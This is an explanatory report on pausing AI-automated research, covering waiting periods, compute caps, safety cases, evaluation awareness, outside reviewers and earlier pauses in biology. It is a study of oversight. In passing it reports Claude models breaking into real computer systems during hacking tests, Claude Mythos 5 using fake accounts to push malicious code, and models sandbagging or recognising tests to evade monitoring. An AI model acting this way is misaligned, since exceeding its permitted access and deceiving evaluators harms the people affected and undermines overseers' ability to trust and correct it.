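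If the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, a 60-day wait sets the company back 10 days and a 14-day wait sets it back a little over two. If the model doubles the speed, the losses are 30 days and seven. The company loses the most time, and will most want to skip the wait, when the new model is a big improvement.

The AI Futures Project has estimated the total delays with its own model of AI progress. The figures for the waits and the training delay come from Lifland, and the figure for the cap comes from Larsen and Dean.

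| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI R&D, and about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and about 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | About a year until the "intelligence explosion" |

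Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. In their estimate, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Häggström's count, which assumes six waits with no progress during any of them, would give delays of 360 and 84 days. The modelled delays are less than half as long because research continues during each wait with an AI system only slightly behind the one being held back.

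Even these estimates may be too high. Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small, and calls this generous. Amodei's version would cover only significantly more capable models. The delays are also medians from wide ranges. The AI Futures Project's forecasters mostly expect AI to fully automate AI R&D during 2027, which leaves little time for the waits to add up. If full automation took ten years instead, there would be many more waits, but each would probably slow progress less because models would improve more slowly.

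The six-week training delay has so little effect in the model because it happens only once and the company's experiments continue. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can use what its researchers have learned since November. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Anthropic could lose much of its lead while the date when the industry reaches dangerous capabilities hardly changes.

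The cap has a much larger effect because it slows research from the first day. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation that makes it possible to check roughly how much:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company cut research from 66% of its computing power to 15%, its researchers would have less than a quarter of the computing power they had before. If the amount of research labour stayed the same, progress would be about half as fast. But AI systems that do research run on the same chips. If their labour fell in the same proportion, progress would be less than a quarter as fast.

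This slowdown would not last if the company kept buying chips. At the recent growth rate of about 3.3 times a year, 15% of its supply would equal 66% of today's supply after roughly 15 months. Its research computing power would stay about 15 months behind where it would otherwise have been, but the company would make some progress in the meantime, so a delay of about a year is plausible.

To keep progress slow, the cap would have to tighten every year or limit the total number of chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports this, finding that if computing power grew half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. That result assumes AI can't keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, and people disagree about whether it can.

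Tadepalli also gives a reason to focus on computing power. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the company would have added research chips as AI made its staff more productive, and that counting those chips lowers AI's share to less than half. If so, restricting chips would address more of the acceleration than METR's estimate implies.

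elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find a cap on computing power for research about as good as a waiting period or freeze on deployment, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research at once and a waiting period does more later, when each new model is a much better researcher than the last. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather block internal deployment than move computing power. If only one rule is politically possible, how strict it is probably matters more than which one is chosen.

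### Whether small steps are worth taking

After reading the terms of the 14-day wait, Häggström revised his comparison with driving through fog. Amodei's plan now looked to him like slowing from 90 km/h to 85 instead of 50. He also objects that Amodei recommends a longer wait but won't adopt it unless competitors do too. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

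Lifland is more supportive of the plan but also thinks it falls far short. He believes it would take many years to make the risk very small, and that no American slowdown could last that long without an agreement with China. Larsen and Dean likewise think the year in their own proposal is probably not enough, so they say governments should use it to make a more lasting arrangement.

Gould and Bostock's objection is harder for Amodei to dismiss, because they apply his own standard of an extra year or two. They estimate that the 60-day wait would produce a delay of about four months. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, since the 60-day wait produced less delay per day of waiting than the 14-day one.

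The best argument for starting small is that a short wait can become a longer one. Amodei says even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Lifland thinks the 14-day experiment is useful practice. Anthropic will have to decide which models count, when training has ended and what its staff may do in the meantime. A legislature could learn from Anthropic's mistakes. Amodei also believes companies copy each other's good practices, partly because they compete for the same recruits. A rival could adopt a 14-day wait without giving up much.

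These are good reasons to try a short wait, but they depend on what happens after it. Two weeks of testing may catch an obvious fault before the model works on its successor's code, but the research can begin on day 15 even if the tests have found something worrying. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar describes a forecast in which a panel put the chance at 19% that a deliberate slowdown, voluntary or compulsory, would delay by at least a year the arrival of AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

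## What safety validation would have to show

A pause that depends on safety ends only when the developer can argue convincingly that the model is safe. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power call this a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### A safety case in outline

A company that wanted to resume using a model for AI research would need a narrower claim than "this model is safe," which is too vague to check. It might claim that it can use one exact version of the model for AI research for six months, under listed precautions, with less than a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The claim would also have to cover indirect harm, because a research model could cause harm by planting a flaw in its successor. If the company retrained the model or gave it access to new systems, it would have to check the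 claim again.

Four sub-claims could support the main one.

| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | What could make the evidence misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability to cause great harm | Tests of hacking, sabotage and research skill, and a record of what the model has done in practice | The model does badly on purpose, or the tests are too easy |
| It has no tendency to cause harm | Tests that give it chances to misbehave, and a review of how training shaped it | The model recognises the tests, or misbehaves only in rare situations |
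| People would notice misbehaviour in time | Planted examples of misbehaviour, and the share that monitoring catches | Real misbehaviour looks different from the planted kind |
| Nobody can steal its weights | Attempted break-ins by hired experts | Real attackers have more time, money or inside help |

If a model can't cause great harm, its aims hardly matter, so good evidence of inability could almost carry the argument alone. Once a model is capable, the company has to rely on its good behaviour, or on people noticing bad behaviour early enough to stop it. Theft is a separate route to disaster, because a thief could switch off the monitoring and train the good behaviour away. Roughly,

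chance of catastrophe ≈ (able × tries × missed) + theft

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model could cause a catastrophe, a 2% chance that it would try if it could, and a 10% chance that nobody would stop it. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If theft adds another 0.5%, most of the danger comes from theft, and better alignment tests would barely change the total.

Multiplying also treats the precautions as more independent than they are. A model that can hide bad aims from its testers is probably also good at evading monitoring afterwards. If monitoring missed 80% of such a model's attempts, the risk from misbehaviour would be eight times as high.

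Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes fairly close to a full safety case. It covers the company's models as of July 15 and uses eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. One claim is that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic rates its precautions as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have this problem, so the argument for low risk depends heavily on the problem being absent.

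Anthropic gives four reasons for "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Each reason alone supports at most "unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the initial chance of hidden misalignment is 20%, and three independent pieces of evidence are each three times as likely to appear if the model is fine. Together they reduce the chance to under 1%. But if all three depend on the same assumption, such as that the model didn't know it was being tested, they may provide little more evidence than one, which would leave the chance at about 8%.

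### How good the evidence is now

Evidence about ability is the easiest to collect. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 came out, METR (2026) assessed its research skill mostly from information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, such as an open-ended research task and a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

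Results like these are becoming less reassuring. In a test called MirrorCode, agents have to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could do this for programs that would take people weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also found that these abilities were getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Both trends weaken any safety case that relies on a model being incapable.

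No developer can honestly claim that its models have no harmful tendencies. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. To make a realistic safety case, a developer would have to argue that the known problems won't lead to catastrophe and that no worse ones remain undiscovered.

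Misbehaviour can also go unnoticed for months, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and they found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic didn't find a fourth incident, which dated from January, until August, when it was gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

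Fixing a badly configured test after seven months may be soon enough, but it would be much too late if a research model had spent those months working on its successor.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each task, and evaluators run *n* independent tests without seeing it happen. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95% confidence, the evaluators can rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

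(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate that evaluators can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so evaluators would need about 4.7 million tests in total to bring it back to one in a million.

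Even a failure rate of one in a million could be too high. If a company's agents did 10 million tasks a year, that rate would mean ten failures a year. For there to be only a 1% chance of any failure in those 10 million tasks, the rate would have to be about one in a billion, and establishing that would take three billion tests without a failure. Most failures wouldn't be catastrophic, and monitoring might catch the ones that could be. But testing alone can't show that agents are anywhere near as safe as people expect, say, an aircraft to be.

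Running millions of tests is manageable when tasks are short. Ten thousand copies of a model working on one-hour tasks would finish three million of them in under two weeks. If each task took a week, as some research projects do, the same copies would need almost six years. OpenAI has tried to predict how a model will behave after release by simulating its use in about 1.3 million conversations. The method could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

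The tests also have to be independent. Three million variations on 1,000 situations may reveal little more than 1,000 tests would, and 1,000 tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 3 in 1,000. Agents that can message each other, like those that attacked Hugging Face, aren't independent either, since one agent's bad idea can spread to hundreds of others.

### When the model recognises the test

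The 3/n rule also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose it recognises 99% of the three million tests and behaves well whenever it does. Only the other 30,000 provide evidence about real use, so the evaluators can rule out only failure rates above one in 10,000, rather than one in a million. They probably won't know which 30,000 tests to count. If the model recognises every test, running more doesn't help.

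Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it became a practical problem for safety reports in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

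Safety test results can be hard to interpret. For a hacking test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet. The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models behaved better. But they disagreed about whether training had improved or the newer models were better at telling that they were in a test. The better scores fit both explanations, but only the first would mean that the newer models are safer.

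Training can cause a similar problem even if the model never thinks about tests. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish alignment benchmark results, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

A model can also behave worse because it thinks it is being tested. In all four incidents that Anthropic studied, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. If Claude believed them, it may have seen no harm in breaking into computers it thought were simulated. A model that often suspects it is in a simulation could therefore be more dangerous in real use than its test results suggest.

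Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise as tests by building them from real work, or they can study records of real use. The second option is difficult during a pause, because a model that nobody may use produces no such records. A developer could resume research use on a small scale, with close supervision, and expand it as evidence accumulated. That would probably be more informative than running many more artificial tests, but it would require accepting some risk before the safety case is complete.

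### Whether people still understand the research

A safety case also needs people who understand the work well enough to judge it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* makes this the first of four minimum safeguards, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The paper asks frontier developers to:

1. understand the safety-critical details of how they train, test and safeguard their systems, even when AI does much of that work;
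2. be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run;
3. quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models that only their own staff use;
4. have security good enough to stop both people and AI systems from stealing critical software, including model weights.

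The paper recommends having the safeguards on understanding and computing power in place by the time AI does most of a company's research and engineering. It considers that point reached if giving up AI agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its researchers and engineers. It recommends having disclosure and security ready before AI can improve itself to catastrophic levels quickly, with fairly little computing power and help from only a handful of people. The paper describes these thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action. In April 2025, it warned that most of the safety practices would take more than two years to prepare.

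A company could put all four safeguards in place without showing that any particular model is safe. The safeguards are closer to a minimum for continuing automated research than to a complete case for ending a pause. They would still make such a case more believable, because evidence isn't very convincing if nobody at the company understands it.

Researchers already risk losing their understanding of the work AI does for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's R&D work. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves, but the person doesn't have to understand the result. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

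The proposed remedy resembles a thesis defence. An independent auditor picks a piece of finished work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. The work may consist of hundreds of code changes made by AI agents, but the people who directed it and accepted the results have to answer for all of it. They get too little notice to study for the audit. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they explain what the work does, why they chose that design, how it can fail and what the experiments found. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers.

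The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, and reasonable familiarity with the results. This knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as at least one person can answer the auditor's questions about each important part. The team doesn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field as a whole can explain.

The team can pass, pass on condition that it improves its understanding of a less important part, or fail. After a failure, the company has to halt all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend a whole unit's permission to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases. Individual employees should face no penalty, because a penalty would give them a strong reason to bluff.

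The same probability calculation applies to the audits as to the clean tests. If the responsible staff don't understand a fraction *f* of the work, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When *f* is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one, but when *f* is 5%, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. Even if 17 audits in a row passed, staff might still not understand as much as 16% of the work, at 95% confidence. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose some of the work because it looks suspicious and pick the rest at random.

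Comprehension audits are still a proposal, and a team that understands its code perfectly can still train a dangerous model. But the audits would reveal when a manager has approved work that nobody understood, which tests of the model can't do. They would also slow automated research to roughly the speed at which people can follow it. A company in a race would see this as a serious drawback, while a supporter of pacing might consider it the main benefit.

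### METR's review of Anthropic's report

On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. The reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

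METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on their training or the company's safeguards. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

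Of the sub-claims outlined above, METR accepted the one about ability and found the support for the others too weak to rely on. That was enough for the July models, since a model that can't cause a catastrophe doesn't need to be trustworthy. But this argument stops holding as models improve, and a pause on AI that can do AI research would apply to exactly the models for which inability is hardest to show.

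METR had reached similar verdicts before. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from that summer's models as very low but not fully negligible in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which they described as practice for possible future duties. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), already relying partly on the models' limited abilities.

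In May, METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's February argument that automated R&D posed very little risk. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. METR agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in any key field. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

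By November, even the argument from ability looked less secure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had much better access this time, though readers can't check most of its reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous.

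### The case against relying on safety cases

Writing for the AI Futures Project in 2026, Alek Westover argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* against making the pace of AI development depend on safety cases at all, at least for now. Westover criticises a rule under which a company must convince outside auditors before deploying a model and halt development if it cannot.

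Westover's first objection is that the rule acts too late. He imagines a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. A company that stopped only when the box predicted harm could already have developed dangerous methods that a thief could steal before it deployed anything. Westover cites press reports that outside researchers had recently got inside Anthropic. He compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

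Waiting also makes it harder for companies and countries to coordinate. Rivals have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, because the company has not yet made the sacrifice that slowing down now would require. If the halt comes suddenly, there may not be enough time to negotiate. The rule could also discourage companies from releasing models or running risky tests, which would leave the public less aware of what AI can do.

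Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, and they would face heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models. He also worries about favouritism between companies, and about pausing so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

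People who want evidence before each step can answer the point about timing by asking for the evidence earlier. Carlsmith's proposed checks at each new level of capability and the limits that Altman and Brockman suggested would both come before a company reached the edge. A company could also have to get a safety case approved before training a model or using it internally. Anthropic already describes a review before internal deployment. A safety case that includes theft, like the one outlined above, takes security into account, but it would have to cover the company's research methods as well as one model's weights.

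The objection that no sound method exists is harder to answer. In principle, the lack of a method favours caution, because if nobody can make a convincing case, the company doesn't get permission. Westover would reply that auditors under pressure won't apply the rule that way. The record so far doesn't settle this. METR has published sharp criticism of Anthropic's evidence, even though the company held a veto over at least one of the reviews, but it has agreed with the overall conclusion about risk each time. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an outside reviewer says no and a company stands to lose months of work.

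Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, shares much of Westover's doubt about the method. She thinks the companies' claims are too vague to verify and that outside groups should first produce far more evidence about the risk. She wants them to publish as much of it as possible, so that other companies can copy what works and independent scientists can challenge the conclusions. Shared standards could then develop. On this view, today's imperfect reports are useful because people can find the mistakes in them, as METR did with the miscounted survey answer.

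Westover isn't against assessing risk, but he wants to slow down before the science matures. As a stopgap, he suggests barring models made in the last six months, or those made after January 2026, from AI R&D, or limiting the computing power that companies use for such research, perhaps to zero. These rules are much easier to write than a standard for safety cases. But a six-month wait, like Amodei's shorter one, ends whether or not the model is safe.

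Westover would also seek an international ban that lasts until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. Ending the ban would also require a judgement about safety, so his plan only delays the need for something like a safety case. The delay would be valuable if researchers used it to develop better methods. Otherwise, governments would eventually face the same decision with evidence not much better than METR had in October.

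## Who reviews the evidence and who decides to resume

Before a pause can end, someone has to check the safety case and someone has to decide whether it is good enough. Today the company that built the model mostly does both, even though every week of delay costs it money. Some proposals would bring outside evaluators into the companies, some would move the decision to an independent board committee or a government agency, and some would do both.

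### A review in seven steps

The review would start when someone gave notice that a model had reached the trigger, and it would continue after the company resumed work. The table shows one way to arrange the review.

| Step | Who acts | Who has to show what | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company's safety officer, an employee or an outside evaluator | Whoever gives notice needs only a reasonable suspicion | A model with overdue tests counts as having reached the trigger |
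| Evidence | Company officers, who sign for its accuracy | The company must show that the model is safe enough for a stated use | The pause continues |
| Assessment | Outside evaluators | They must explain their findings and list what they couldn't check | Unchecked claims count as unproven |
| Decision | An agency or, without one, an independent board committee | The company must meet a standard published in advance | The pause continues, and the decision-maker must explain the delay |
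| Conditions | The decision-maker sets them and evaluators check them | The company must show that it meets each one | Permission stops until it does |
| Appeal | A separate panel | Whoever appeals must show an error | The first decision stands |
| Re-examination | Evaluators and the decision-maker, after six months or a serious incident | The company must renew its case | Permission expires |

The company will usually be the first to know that its model has reached the trigger, but it has a reason to delay finding out. Other people therefore need a way to report it too. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that the US government's new AI task force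 told companies in October to report rogue behaviour by their models. Such reports help with accidents, but a model can become able to do a research team's work without causing one.

A suspicion should be enough to start a pause, because a company can quickly rebut a suspicion that is clearly wrong. It makes sense for the company to carry the burden of proof after that, since it holds nearly all the evidence and can run more tests. But reviewers who never had to justify a refusal could keep a pause going forever, so they would need to tell the company what evidence was missing.

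American chemicals law shows why it matters what happens when a review deadline passes without a decision. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical notified the Environmental Protection Agency and could usually go ahead after 90 days unless the agency acted. A chemical could therefore reach the market because the agency had not objected in time. Since Congress changed the law in 2016, the agency has had to reach a finding on each chemical before the company can go ahead. The Government Accountability Office found that from 2017 to 2022 the agency finished its reviews within 90 days less than 10% of the time. A company may now have to wait for reasons unrelated to safety.

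If no response from the reviewers counted as approval to resume, a company could get approval by sending them more material than they could read in time. If the pause instead continued until the reviewers approved, the company would have a reason to send clear evidence early, but a shortage of reviewers could turn the pause into a ban.

If only the company could appeal, reviewers would learn that only refusals get challenged, which would pressure them to approve. Letting evaluators and the company's own safety staff challenge approvals would help balance that pressure.

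### Who makes the decision

Company officers know the model best and can decide fastest, but they have the most to lose from a refusal to resume. Independent directors face less of that pressure and have the formal power to overrule the chief executive, but they depend on managers for information and on staff to accept their decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. This suggests that a board would struggle to enforce an unpopular pause, although the dispute wasn't about a safety review of a particular model.

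Outside evaluators such as METR gain less from an approval than the company does. But nobody elected them, and without legal powers they need the company's permission to access its systems. A government agency can have legal authority and some accountability to voters. It can also be slow, or answer to a president who opposes a slowdown, as Trump does.

It seems best for evaluators to judge the evidence and for an agency to decide whether to resume. That decision also requires weighing medical benefits, foreign competitors and how much risk the public will accept, and experts on AI testing have no special authority on those questions. If the evaluators published their findings first, an agency that overruled them would have to do so openly.

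Requiring several reviewers to approve a model lets fewer dangerous models through but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 20% of safe ones. If two reviewers must both approve and their mistakes are independent, 4% of dangerous models and 64% of safe ones get through. With three reviewers, the figures are 0.8% and 51%. The real protection would be weaker, because reviewers who all read the same file from the company would tend to make the same mistakes.

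Letting the company consult five of these reviewers and use any favourable opinion would be much worse, because it could then get a dangerous model approved 67% of the time. Who chooses the reviewer therefore matters at least as much as the number of reviewers.

### Embedded evaluators

Most outside reviews have begun when a company handed over a report or a finished model. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" instead. Their job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Evaluators present during training could notice problems that someone who read only the final report would probably miss, such as the company dropping an awkward test or a model starting research work before its review ended.

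In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants legislation to require them at other frontier companies. But the public may not see everything evaluators learn. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, for example.

Amodei compares the evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for an agency that has a legal right to see the bank's records and can restrict its business. In February 2018, after widespread abuses of customers at Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Before it could grow again, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and have an outside firm review the changes. The Federal Reserve ended this pause on growth in June 2025, more than seven years later. The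 bank continued to serve its customers throughout.

Anthropic's evaluators have a much weaker position. In the role Amodei describes, they verify, report and advise, but they can't stop a training run, block the use of a model for research or decide when a pause should end. Anthropic could also withdraw their access because the commitment is voluntary, though this would damage its reputation.

Legal powers don't help if supervisors hesitate to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's problems and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they found.

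*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also calls for independent examiners inside AI companies, citing the oversight of nuclear power plants and the Pentagon staff who work in weapons contractors' factories. Under this plan, government agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. Examiners could then check every company against the same standard, whereas Anthropic's evaluators mainly check Anthropic against its own promises.

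### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The company signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

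The two-page accord, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also ensures that the models don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
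3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The auditor in the third layer assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the controls are good enough or whether the model is safe, so a monitoring system designed to catch one attack in ten could pass.

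None of the four layers expressly gives anyone the power to stop a release. The board committee comes closest, because it must ensure that the company fixes problems, and it could reasonably conclude that fixing a serious one requires holding a model back. But the layers don't make AI research ability a trigger for a pause, and they include no procedure for ending one. Their most useful feature here may be that monitoring starts during training, so an auditor could examine a model long before release.

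Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start, and that the vice president praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them.

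Trump then set up the task force that asked for incident reports, the Super Intelligence Force, whose formation CBS News covered in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. In December the companies agreed on dates with the task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor will check. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

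In a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) regards the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. Six competitors agreed on outside audits and board oversight without waiting for Congress. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms less generously as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

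### Two earlier pauses in biology

Biologists and their funders have paused dangerous research before and resumed it after a review. The two best-known American cases ended differently.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function virus research |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | July 1974 to February 1975 | October 17, 2014 to December 19, 2017 |
| Scope | Adding new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes to bacteria, and joining animal virus DNA to DNA that can copy itself | New federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals |
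| Who began it | Eleven scientists, in a published letter | The White House and the health department |
| Who ended it | Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
| Rules that followed | NIH guidelines in June 1976 that matched precautions to risk | Review by a health department panel before funding |

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources. Paul Berg and the group he led worried that experiments with it might create bacteria that spread disease or cancer. Their 1974 letter asked scientists everywhere to hold off on those experiments voluntarily, and no one is known to have broken the moratorium. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions where the estimated danger was higher, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. One precaution was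 to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory.

The people who ended that moratorium were mostly scientists who wanted to do the experiments. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they had made public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about half a year while a panel made up mainly of non-expert residents examined them. The panel heard from scientists on both sides and recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards. It's a small example, but it shows that non-experts can review technical evidence if experts who disagree are willing to explain it to them.

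The gain-of-function pause followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories, including the mishandling of anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials. A federal advisory board spent about a year and a half on its review, using a contractor's risk assessment of about 1,000 pages. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December, the health department adopted its review procedure, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The pause had initially stopped 21 projects, but NIH granted exceptions for 10 of them.

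Under the new procedure, a panel advised on the risks and benefits of each project, and the funding agency made the final decision. In 2019, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected that the government had approved experiments without disclosing who had reviewed them or why they had passed. In May 2025, Trump again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials could write a new policy.

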